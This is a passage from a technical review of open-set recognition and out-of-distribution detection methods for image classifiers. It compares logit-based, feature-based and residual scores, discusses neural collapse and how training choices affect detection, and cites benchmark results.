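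| Unknown images | Average residual | Maximum logit | Residual alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 86.8% | 76.8% | 89.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 85.7% | 80.6% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 63.0% | 81.6% | 83.9% |
| Textures | 8.16 | 81.7% | 97.7% | 98.9% |

The residual alone is excellent on textures but does worse than the maximum logit on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. Wang and colleagues explain that the residual carries no information about which class an image resembles, and that the iNaturalist images deviate least from the principal space. (ImageNet-O contains only images selected because they fool detectors, which may put logit scores at a particular disadvantage.) ViM, which combines the residual with the logits, did better than either alone on all four datasets, so each contains information that the other lacks.

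On ViT-B/16 the gain was much smaller. ViM averaged 96.2%, the energy score 94.9%, and the residual alone 92.9%. A smaller gain would be expected if fewer directions are invisible to the logits, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because this transformer was also trained on a much larger set of images and there was little room for improvement.

### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes a more general explanation of why logit scores fail, which is that deep open-set methods detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A teapot shown to a classifier of cats and dogs activates few of the features for fur, ears and snouts, so all its logits are low and a threshold rejects it. A fox activates many of these features and gets a high logit, whatever else is in the picture. In the small example,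 the maximum logit can reject an unknown image at (2, 0, 0), but it will accept one at (5, 0, 6) or even (5, 0, 600).

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this problem the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to confidently mistake new classes for very similar known ones.

Under the hypothesis, the evidence of novelty could be lost at either of two points. It may be present in h but have little weight in the winning logit, in which case a score on h can recover it. Or the network may never have learned a feature that responds to the novelty, in which case the evidence is missing from h too.

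### COSTARR: features before and after weighting

In COSTARR, Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that useful evidence is often present in h but that the class weights suppress it. The logit of class j is bⱼ plus the sum of these products of weights and features:

Hⱼ = (Wⱼ₁h₁, …, Wⱼ_D h_D)

Many of the weights are close to zero, because a feature that matters for one class is often irrelevant to another. Small weights help to tell known classes apart, but they also reduce the effect of unexpected activations on the logits when an image belongs to an unknown class. This is the attenuation hypothesis, from which Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a detector should use both h and Hⱼ.

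They found that every feature has a substantial weight for at least one class and a weight near zero for others. An unusual activation may therefore change some other class's logit without affecting the largest one, which is the only one the maximum-logit score uses. Their argument doesn't require a direction that affects none of the logits.

COSTARR computes its score as follows:

1. Let j be the class with the largest logit, and join h and Hⱼ into one vector C with 2D entries.
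2. Compare C with μ, the average of the same vector over training images of class j that the network labelled correctly. The similarity is ½(1 + cos(C, μ)), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Rescale the largest logit to λ = (zⱼ − z_min)/(z_max − z_min), where z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest logits among correctly labelled training images. Set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
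4. Multiply the two. The score is λ · ½(1 + cos(C, μ)), and a low score means "unknown".

Suppose the average feature vector of the first class in the small example is (5, 0, 0). The products for that class are (5, 0, 0) for both images, so comparing the products alone gives both images a similarity of 1. The features alone give the unknown image a similarity of 0.82, and the joined vector gives it 0.88. Adding the products weakens the separation here, so experiments are needed to justify including them.

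Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with class 389 of ImageNet on Hiera-H, a large transformer. The average logit was 8.96 for 40 known images and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to the same class. The average COSTARR scores were 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unknown ones. The unknown images came from NINCO, a collection of 5,879 images that its makers checked one by one to exclude ImageNet objects.

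They also removed parts of the score to see which mattered. The table shows the area under the OSCR curve with NINCO images as the unknowns. ConvNeXtV2-H is a large modern convolutional network.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 62.5% | 73.5% | 70.6% |
| MSP | 66.4% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Products alone | 36.5% | 77.2% | 80.7% |
| Features alone | 68.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
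| Both, without the logit | 69.0% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Both, with the logit (COSTARR) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 81.2% |

The full score is the best in every column, as the hypothesis predicts, but the differences between features, products and both are tiny on the two large networks. The biggest improvement on Hiera-H, from 70.6% to 80.7%, comes from replacing the maximum logit with the products alone. The logit is the sum of these products plus b, so most of the gain seems to come from comparing the products one by one with the class's usual pattern. In the sum, a surplus in one feature can make up for a deficit in another. The extra information in the unweighted features contributes much less.

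In ResNet-50, however, the products alone did far worse than the features alone. In the supplement, Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that the products are a weaker description in this network and that COSTARR's gains there come from adding the features. But the 36.5% could reflect poor classification as much as poor detection, because the versions without the logit also use the highest similarity to pick the class, and the OSCR curve counts a mislabelled known image as an error.

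### Are the features of unknown images longer or shorter?

Length matters because a logit is a product of lengths and an angle:

zⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ ‖h‖ cos θ + bⱼ

where wⱼ is the row of W for class j and θ is the angle between wⱼ and h. Doubling the length of h doubles every logit, apart from b. This helps detection if known images have longer features than unknown ones, and harms it if they have shorter ones.

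In an early study, Vaze and colleagues measured the average feature length during training and saw it grow much more for known classes than for unknown ones. Length alone was a surprisingly good score for detecting unknown classes, which was one of their reasons for recommending the maximum logit over softmax.

*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite for large ImageNet networks. For one class on ViT-H, another large transformer, known images had an average feature length of 3.48. Images from five other datasets that the network assigned to this class had averages between 5.26 and 5.92. These unknown images are not a random sample, since each had to score higher for this class than for any other, but they are the ones a detector most needs to reject.

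PostMax, their method, divides the largest logit by ‖h‖. Apart from the bias b, this leaves only ‖wⱼ‖ cos θ, so PostMax mostly measures direction. In the same example, the result averaged 2.64 for known images and between 1.49 and 1.84 for unknown ones. PostMax then converts the result to a probability using a curve fitted to known images, which doesn't change how images are ranked. On Hiera-H, its AUROC was 87% on NINCO and 95% on OpenImage-O, compared with 79% and 80% for the maximum logit.

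Cruz and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the reversal is due to the number of classes, because stray activations seldom add up to a strong response for any class in a small network but often do with 1,000 classes. They advise engineers to check whether unknown images have longer or shorter features than known ones, and to multiply by the length instead of dividing if they are shorter. That check requires unknown images, which the usual recipe for reuse doesn't. A wrong guess would make the score worse, and even on ImageNet the division doesn't always help. On the ResNet-50 in the COSTARR supplement, PostMax had an AUROC of 72.2% on NINCO, slightly below the maximum logit's 72.9%.

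GHOST avoids having to guess. Rabinowitz and colleagues store the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature for each class, and measure how far a new image deviates from its predicted class k:

s = |h₁ − μ₁|/σ₁ + … + |h_D − μ_D|/σ_D

The score is z_k/s. A vector that is much too long or too short for the class has a large s, which lowers the score. On ViT-H, GHOST reached an AUROC of 91% on NINCO, against 83% for the MSP and 79% for the maximum logit.

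GHOST did poorly on DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network. Rabinowitz and colleagues link this to the results of a statistical test that checks whether each feature follows a bell curve within each class. The test rejected that assumption for 8.3% of the combinations of class and feature on DenseNet-121 but only 2.8% on ViT-H. They recommend running the test, which needs only images of known classes, before using GHOST. They attribute the 2.8% to chance, but this is doubtful because they had applied a correction designed to make even one false rejection unlikely. The roughly 36,000 rejections among 1.28 million tests on ViT-H therefore suggest real departures from the bell curve, which GHOST apparently tolerates.

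Feature length also distorts the ordinary Mahalanobis score, which assumes that features scatter around their class mean in the same way for every class. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) point out that, under this assumption, features of the same class would have nearly equal lengths in a high-dimensional space. In SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, they found that lengths varied widely both within and between classes. Images with short features received scores typical of known classes whether they were known or not, and the score's FPR95 on NINCO was 58.2%.

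Müller and Hein's remedy is to L2-normalize the features before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. On SwinV2-B, this lowered the FPR95 on NINCO to 31.3%. Averaged over 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unknown images, the FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 41.9% for ViM and 49.0% for the maximum logit. The ordinary Mahalanobis score on SwinV2-B also failed 10 of 17 tests with noise and other simple synthetic images, but passed all of them after normalization. Müller and Hein explain that images with little variation, such as a plain black square, tend to produce short feature vectors.

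Normalization made three of the 44 networks worse: a ResNet-50 (from 49.5% to 52.0%) and two vision transformers whose feature lengths were already regular. The method also can't detect differences in length alone. After normalization, (2, 0, 0) and (50, 0, 0) are identical to (5, 0, 0), although (5, 0, 6) is still far from it.

### When logits do better

The maximum logit needs no training images, uses no extra memory and leaves the classifier's labels unchanged. Most of the methods that beat it also use it, with Mahalanobis++ the main exception. PostMax and GHOST divide it by a number computed from h, COSTARR multiplies a rescaled version by a similarity, and ViM uses the closely related energy score. Their results support adding information from h to the logits much more strongly than they support discarding the logits.

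Keeping the labels protects accuracy on known classes, but PostMax, GHOST and COSTARR keep them too. With thresholds that preserved 95% of ViT-H's accuracy on known classes, GHOST accepted 35% of the NINCO images and the maximum logit accepted 51%.

The argument for using logits is stronger when the unknown classes are close to the known ones. Müller and Hein's FPR95 results for SwinV2-B show the contrast (lower is better). SSB-hard contains ImageNet-21K classes chosen because they are close in meaning to the 1,000 known classes.

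| Unknown images | Energy score | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 47.8% | 81.4% | 62.0% |
| NINCO | 38.3% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Textures | 50.9% | 41.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 26.3% | 23.2% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist | 13.9% | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The energy score is clearly better than Mahalanobis++ on SSB-hard but worse everywhere else. Near unknowns probably share most of the known classes' features, so they deviate little from the usual patterns, and the strength of the evidence for one particular class becomes more useful. This advantage depends on the network. On two other networks that Müller and Hein examined in the same detail, Mahalanobis++ was slightly better on SSB-hard too. Logits detected the iNaturalist plants better than the residual did on BiT, but they are not always the better choice for those plants.

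A second advantage of output scores is that their thresholds can transfer better to harder unknowns. Cruz and colleagues measure "operational open-set accuracy" by choosing a threshold on one set of unknown images and testing it on others. When they chose it on easy unknowns and tested Hiera-H on SSB-hard (which they call 21K-P Hard), the MSP handled 67.3% of the images correctly and PostMax 63.4%, even though PostMax ranked the same images better (77% AUROC against 73%). In the COSTARR supplement, where the threshold also came from a different dataset, the MSP beat COSTARR on these images with all five networks.

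Rabinowitz and colleagues blame the dataset, because an audit had found that more than 40% of it overlaps with ImageNet. Cruz and colleagues had stated that there was no overlap. The overlap lowers a detector's score when it correctly accepts a known object. Mislabelled images may well account for part of the MSP's lead, but the choice of threshold may too, and these experiments can't separate the two. Until someone repeats the experiments on a cleaned set of near unknowns, an operator who has to set a threshold without realistic examples has some reason to prefer the MSP, even on a network where scores on h give a better AUROC.

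## What does closed-world training discard before the last layers?

The layers before the final linear layer may already have discarded information that would help detect unknown classes, leaving it out of the pre-logit features h. Training penalises a network only for confusing the known classes with one another. Suppose the known classes are red squares and blue circles. A network can label every training image correctly by measuring redness and ignoring shape. If h records only redness, a red triangle gets the same features as a red square, and no score computed from h can tell them apart.

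Something similar can happen with photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score on h detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without using features that distinguish cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues plotted the two main directions of the features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. The plot omits the other 510 directions, though, so a different score on h may still separate dogs from cats.

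### Later layers cannot add information

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so two images with identical activations at one layer have identical activations at every later layer. Images with identical activations at a later layer can still differ at earlier ones. For example, the red square and the red triangle have different pixels but the same h.

Any score computed from a layer's output can also be computed from its input by running the layer first. The highest AUROC that any score could reach therefore stays the same or falls from each layer to the next. The data processing inequality is a more general form of this rule.

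In a ResNet, the rule holds between the outputs of whole residual blocks but not for every convolution, because a block's input skips past the convolutions inside it. The rule also requires the full activations, so it doesn't cover averaged maps from earlier layers. For example, averaging an edge map gives about the same numbers for a square as for four separate lines scattered over the image, while later layers can use the edges' positions to tell them apart.

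### Information that a score cannot find

Choosing the best possible score may require examples of the unknown classes. Raw pixels contain all the information there is, but irrelevant variation can outweigh the differences that matter. In Kong and Ramanan's experiments, nearest-neighbour distances on pixels were hardly better than chance.

Suppose a layer has d independent features, each with variance 1 among known images, and images of an unknown class differ from known ones by 5 in a single feature. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages d for known images, with a standard deviation of √(2d), and d + 25 for unknown images. If d = 1, the AUROC is above 99.9%. If d = 10,000, the standard deviation is 141, much larger than the difference of 25, and the AUROC is about 55%. The information is just as complete in both cases, and a score that used only the right feature would still have an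 AUROC above 99.9%. But there is no way to tell from the known images which feature that is.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that if the unknown images have the same covariance S as the known ones and a mean that differs by Δ, the AUROC of a Gaussian score fitted on known images depends on Δ only through the length of S^(−1/2)Δ. After whitening by S^(−1/2), the score is therefore no more sensitive to a shift in the direction of the unknowns than to an equally large shift in any other direction.

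The gap between the information in real features and what a score detects can be large. Balachandran took the features h from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 images as unknowns. A linear classifier trained on examples of both reached an AUROC of 95.3% on held-out images. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, fitted only on known images, reached 63.5%. Most of the loss in this case came from the score, and using an earlier layer could have raised the linear classifier's AUROC by at most 4.7 points.

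### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 what happens to h when engineers keep training a classifier after it already labels all its training images correctly. They called it neural collapse, and it has four properties:

1. Within each class, the features of the training images shrink towards the class mean (NC1).
2. Measured from the average of all classes, the class means become equally long and spread out with equal angles between them, as far apart as possible (NC2).
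3. The row of W for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean (NC3).
4. The network picks the class whose mean is nearest to h (NC4).

With three classes, the means in NC2 form an equilateral triangle. If its centre is the origin and its corners are at distance 1, the means are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Any two are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between them is −1/2. For K classes the cosine is −1/(K − 1), the lowest value possible when every pair has the same cosine. This is because the sum of K vectors of length 1 with cosine c between each pair has squared length K + K(K − 1)c, which can't be negative, so c can't be below −1/(K − 1). With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the means are almost perpendicular.

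K class means need K − 1 dimensions to form this arrangement. With three classes, the means span a plane, which leaves 510 of a ResNet-18's 512 dimensions unused. ImageNet's thousand classes would need 999 dimensions, more than a ResNet-18 or a ViT-B/16 has, so neither can reach NC2 exactly when trained on ImageNet.

Researchers usually measure NC1 as

NC1 = (1/K) tr(S S_B†)

where S is the covariance of features around their class means, S_B is the covariance of the class means around their own average, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. Lower values mean stronger collapse. If features in the triangle scatter around each corner with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, NC1 is 0.33. With a standard deviation of 0.1 it is 0.013. The pseudo-inverse ignores scatter outside the plane of the class means, so a low NC1 doesn't guarantee that known images leave the remaining dimensions empty.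 Residual scores such as ViM depend on those dimensions.

Real networks can come close to complete collapse on their training images. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs. The average cosine between features of the same class was 0.98, where complete collapse would give 1. The average cosine between a class's row of W and the mean of another class was −0.110, against a theoretical −1/9 ≈ −0.111. Features of test images from known classes may be more scattered, and these determine how strict a detector's threshold can be.

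### Where do unknown images land?

Neural collapse can help or harm detection, because it describes where known images go but not where unknown ones do. Tighter classes make an unknown image that lands between them easier to detect. For example, an unknown image at the centre of the triangle is at distance 1 from every class mean. If the known classes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the image is only two standard deviations from each mean, and many known images lie as far out. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the image is ten standard deviations away and easy to reject.

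But an unknown image at (1, 0) gets a perfect score however tight the classes are. Collapse may even make this more common. To bring all training images of cats to one point, a network has to remove differences in pose, fur and shape, and this may also remove what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In *MM++*, Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) argue that collapse has this effect and use it to justify adding earlier layers, although their method always keeps h.

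The more optimistic view underlies a method from 2023. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, proposed a fifth property, NC5: as training continues, the average feature vector of unknown images becomes perpendicular to every known class mean. They observed this in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as unknowns. Their score is

NECO(x) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

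where P projects h onto the main directions of the known training features. It resembles NuSA, but takes its directions from the training data instead of W. For vision transformers, they also multiply the score by the maximum logit.

Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that if NC1, NC2 and NC5 all hold, the average of the unknown features has a NECO score of zero for a suitable number of directions, while known images have positive scores. But an average can be perpendicular to the class means even when the individual vectors are not. If the triangle is placed in three dimensions, with one unknown image 0.1 above each corner, the average of the unknown images is (0, 0, 0.1). This is perpendicular to all three class means, so NC5 holds exactly, yet each unknown image has a NECO score above 0.99. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only the average, and add the hypothesis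 that unknown images form a separate cluster.

Ben Ammar and colleagues' results suggest that this is more plausible for far unknowns. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO raised the AUROC on the house numbers of SVHN from 77.3% for the MSP to 88.6%. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are much closer to the known ones, it lowered the AUROC from 75.4% to 70.3%. On ImageNet with a ViT-B/16, NECO averaged 94.1% over five datasets, slightly above ViM's 93.6%. It did less well on DeiT, another vision transformer, which they think may be due to DeiT's different training procedure.

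Li, Xiao and colleagues prove a theorem that resembles NC5 but doesn't confirm it, because it concerns classifier weights rather than the features of unknown images. In their classifier, some rows of W are reserved for classes that have no training images. As the loss approaches its minimum, the known classes form the usual arrangement, and the reserved rows all point in one direction, perpendicular to the known rows. The theorem also treats the features of known images as vectors that training can place anywhere, without modelling how a network computes them from pixels. It therefore can't be used to predict where the features of an image from a new class will land.

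### Controlling collapse

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared collapse and detection across the layers of VGG17, an older convolutional network, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse tended to be better for detection (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for transfer (−0.60), which is how well a new classifier trained on a layer's features can tell the unknown classes apart. Depth may confound these correlations, since later layers differ from earlier ones in more than their degree of collapse.

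They then built networks with an encoder followed by a projector. An extra term in the loss pushes each of the encoder's feature vectors away from its nearest neighbour, which works against collapse. The projector has two layers with weights frozen in the NC2 arrangement, followed by L2 normalization. The table shows averages over eight datasets of unknown images.

| Network | Part | NC1 | FPR95 | Error in telling unknown classes apart |
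|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

The projector's output is computed from the encoder's, so it can't contain more information about the input. The last column suggests that it contains much less about the unknown classes, at least in a form that a simple classifier can use. But detection worked better with the projector's output in all three networks. This is the clearest sign so far that a given score doesn't necessarily work best on the layer with the most information. Harun and colleagues used the energy score, so a distance score might give a different ranking.

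The evidence that collapse itself causes the improvement is weaker. With one projector layer instead of two, VGG17 was slightly more collapsed (NC1 of 0.375 against 0.393) but had a far worse FPR95 (87.4% against 65.1%). An unmodified ViT-Tiny was also more collapsed than the modified version (NC1 of 2.47 against 2.75) but had a worse FPR95 (90.2% against 83.2%). The unmodified VGG17 and ResNet-18 had FPR95s of 94.9% and 97.4%. Random scores would give 95%, so the large gains over these two networks partly reflect unusually poor baselines.

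### Recognising known classes under shift

Other evidence that training discards useful information comes from shifted images, which show known classes but look different from the training images. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze trained networks and fitted a new linear classifier to each layer. They fitted it on shifted images in their few-shot experiments and only on images like the training images in their zero-shot experiments. In both, they chose the best layer using labelled shifted images and tested it on separate ones.

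Three of the nine datasets tested contain groups that are rare in training, such as blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The zero-shot table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group it handled worst.

| Dataset | Classifier on h | Classifier on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

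The gains were smaller for other shifts, at 2 to 5 points for CIFAR-10 images with added noise and similar damage, and less than 1 point for ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions.

An earlier layer can give a better result even when h still contains the information. On Waterbirds, where the background misleads the network about the kind of bird, the layer just before h scored 86.7% in the zero-shot setting, compared with 79.4% for h. When Uselis and Oh fitted the classifiers on shifted images, the two layers scored 94.0% and 93.9%. The information was still in h, but a classifier fitted on the original images relied on the wrong part of it. On CMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which colour predicts the label during training, the best earlier layer of a ResNet stayed 16.8 points ahead of h even with plenty of shifted images. That looks more like a real loss of information,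 similar to the case of the red squares. For vision transformers, the few-shot differences were small, between −0.2 and 1.3 points.

To explain the gains, Uselis and Oh measured how strongly each layer reacts to a shift:

sensitivity = |1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train)|

Here d is the mean squared distance between images of the same group. If d is 10 among training images of blond men and also 10 between those images and the test images, the sensitivity is 0. If d between the training and test images is 15 instead, the sensitivity is 0.5. For rare groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, h was more sensitive than the earlier layers.

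Low sensitivity helps classification because the boundaries fitted on training images still apply when test images stay in the same region. However, it can make a distance-based detector less effective. At a sensitivity of 0, shifted images are on average no further from the training images than the training images are from one another, so the shift can't be detected from the average distance. A system meant to flag any unusual input may therefore do better with h.

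In open-set recognition, a shifted image of a known class should still be accepted as known, so a layer that is insensitive to the shift could prevent false rejections. But this only helps if the same layer still responds to new classes, which Uselis and Oh did not test. A layer whose output never changed would have a perfect sensitivity of 0 but could not detect new classes.

### The "wrong question" argument

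Li, Lu and colleagues use their experiments to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that detectors built on closed-world classifiers are misspecified and no minor change can repair them. A distance score measures whether features are unusual, and a softmax score measures whether the prediction among known classes is uncertain, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

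Their main experiment separates the errors of the Mahalanobis score by cause. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and three sets of unknown images. One of these, ImageNet-OOD, has classes from a larger version of ImageNet that don't overlap with the 1,000 known ones. For each set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses features from both known and unknown images. They attribute the oracle's errors to indistinguishable features. They then computed the Mahalanobis score using only the most useful principal directions, chosen with the help of the unknown images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and they attribute that gap to irrelevant features.

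The directions that helped detect one set of unknowns did not help with others. On ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, the 32 directions selected using ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but clearly worsened it on textures and iNaturalist. An operator who has no examples of the unknowns therefore can't rely on a selection that worked on a benchmark.

Li, Lu and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, and report that it remains above 5% on ImageNet-OOD even for the largest DINOv2 model, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of images. "Irreducible" is too strong for two reasons. First, the oracle is linear, and a curved boundary might separate images that a flat one can't. Second, they define the features as the penultimate layer's, h, and an error that no score on h can avoid may still be avoidable at an earlier layer, where the dog and the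 cat, or the triangle and the square, have not yet merged.

Their theoretical argument uses Bayes' rule. The odds that an image x is unknown are proportional to p(x | unknown) / p(x | known), and images of known classes can be used to estimate only the denominator. A better model of the known data can therefore be worse at detecting unknowns. In their example, known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the true density of the known inputs as a score gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while a badly wrong model centred far to the left of 0 gives 92.1%, the highest any score can reach here.

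But the wrong model does well only because the unknown inputs happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the true model would still reach 85.5%. The argument proves that no detector fitted on known data can be the best for every kind of unknown, but such detectors can still perform well. For example, Mahalanobis++ accepted only 1.6% of the iNaturalist images on SwinV2-B.

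The case against softmax scores depends partly on what counts as an error. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, which makes the network unsure of the label even though the image is familiar. Scores based on the logits separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%, which is a real weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues also report that BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset when the MSP was used as the score. But an open-set system ought to accept these pairs, since SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI.

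Balachandran replies that the gap between an oracle and an ordinary detector is real but varies widely. It was 0.1 points for SVHN against CIFAR-10, between 2 and 10 points for most near unknowns, and 29 points for a newsgroup about Mac hardware. These figures are only a rough guide, because the oracles used measurements of how h changes when parts of the network are disturbed, while the best ordinary scores used different features. In one setting, an ordinary Mahalanobis score on h beat the oracle.

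Balachandran also warns that a poor result can come from a faulty benchmark. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on office documents because the "unknown" class, memos, was among the classes the network had learned. After the network was retrained without memos, the AUROC was 91.1%. Such overlap can't explain the results on ImageNet-OOD, which excludes the known classes by design.

More recent results favour Li, Lu and colleagues when unknown images closely resemble the known data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set and tests 21 post-hoc scores on eight networks. With thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, every combination of score and network also accepted most of the unknown images. Variants of the Mahalanobis score performed best on six of the eight networks, but only by small margins.

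The most direct remedy would be to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li, Lu and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. They think training on many more classes would help more, because a network that has to make more distinctions learns more features, but they don't expect it to remove the problem.

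## Does a better or more broadly trained classifier give better features?

Engineers can also keep the same score and change the network that produces the features. The most obvious change is to train a more accurate classifier, and for several years the evidence for this looked strong.

### Accuracy and detection

Vaze and colleagues (2021) first found the correlation on small benchmarks. They trained a light convolutional network on some classes of a dataset and kept the others as unknowns, for example six known and four unknown classes for CIFAR-10, or 20 and 180 for TinyImageNet. Across datasets and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Part of this comes from pooling datasets of unequal difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from new digits, while TinyImageNet is hard for both tasks, so the two measures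 would rise together across datasets even if better training on any one dataset had no effect on AUROC.

Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because all the networks had the same 1,000 known classes. The correlation across several families of networks was 0.88 for unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant classes. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

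They also showed that better training alone can improve detection. They trained for longer, altered the training images more strongly, and used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rose from a published 57.7% to 82.7% on TinyImageNet, and from 67.7% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10. The average gain over six benchmarks was 13.9 points, and switching from the MSP to the maximum logit added only 1.7. When they made the same training changes to ARPL+CS, a leading specialised method, its average AUROC and that of the maximum logit differed by 0.03 points.

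Vaze and colleagues explain the relation through calibration. When a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability are correct, for example. They expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated, and so to give unknown images lower probabilities. But calibration concerns only images of known classes, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still label every fox a cat with near certainty.

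### Where the relation weakens

Wang and colleagues found the same positive relation on small datasets but an inverse one on large datasets. Their comparison is weak evidence about accuracy in general because it covers only four ways of training, two of which use extra outlier images. Their results for Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, are clearer. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Mixup raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered the average AUROC on six other datasets from 93.4% to 87.8% with the MSP and from 94.5% to 83.5% with the energy score.

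In the largest test so far, *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture and training data fixed. They compared 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, using 21 detection scores and eight sets of unknown images. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2% (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level the correlation was −0.08, too small to be of much practical use. Most networks in the lower range had undergone adversarial training, on images altered to fool them, so the positive correlation may not apply to ordinary networks.

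Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation such as Mixup, which compresses the feature space and narrows the range of the largest logits. The decline was pronounced for ReAct and SCALE, which modify h before computing the energy score, and negligible for GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers. GEN, which needs only the class probabilities, was equally stable, so GRAM's stability is not clear evidence for using more layers.

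The earlier gains started from poorly trained networks, so these results are compatible with them. Better training can considerably improve the features of a poorly trained network, but an engineer who already has a standard ImageNet network can't choose a replacement by accuracy alone.

### Five training methods and five scores

Engineers can also train a classifier with outliers, here taken from classes that don't appear in the test. In their 2026 study, van den Bergh and colleagues compared three methods that do this with two that don't:

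- **Cross-entropy** is ordinary training on the known classes.
- **ARPL** learns a point for each class that represents everything outside it, and pushes the class's features away from that point.
- **Outlier Exposure** trains the network to give all known classes equal probability when the input is an outlier.
- **Objectosphere** does much the same, but also pushes the features of outliers towards zero and those of known images beyond a minimum length.
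- **K+1** adds one output to the classifier and labels every outlier with it.

They combined each method with the MSP, the maximum logit, OpenMax (on h), PostMax and GHOST. The small tests used four CIFAR-10 classes as knowns. The unknowns were 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes, and the outliers were the same number of other classes. The large tests used ResNet-50s on the ImageNet divisions P1, P2 and P3. With the MSP, the areas under the OSCR curve were as follows.

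| Training | CIFAR, 50 unknown classes | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.4% | 75.6% | 64.9% | 78.1% |
| ARPL | 90.6% | 76.4% | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.2% | 77.4% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| Objectosphere | 96.2% | 77.7% | 67.8% | 78.1% |
| K+1 | 96.3% | 77.5% | 68.5% | 77.8% |

Outliers added almost six points on CIFAR but nothing on P3, where they closely resemble the known classes. The methods do differ on P3 under the other scores.

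| Training | MSP | Maximum logit | OpenMax | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.1% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| ARPL | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 77.7% | 77.0% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
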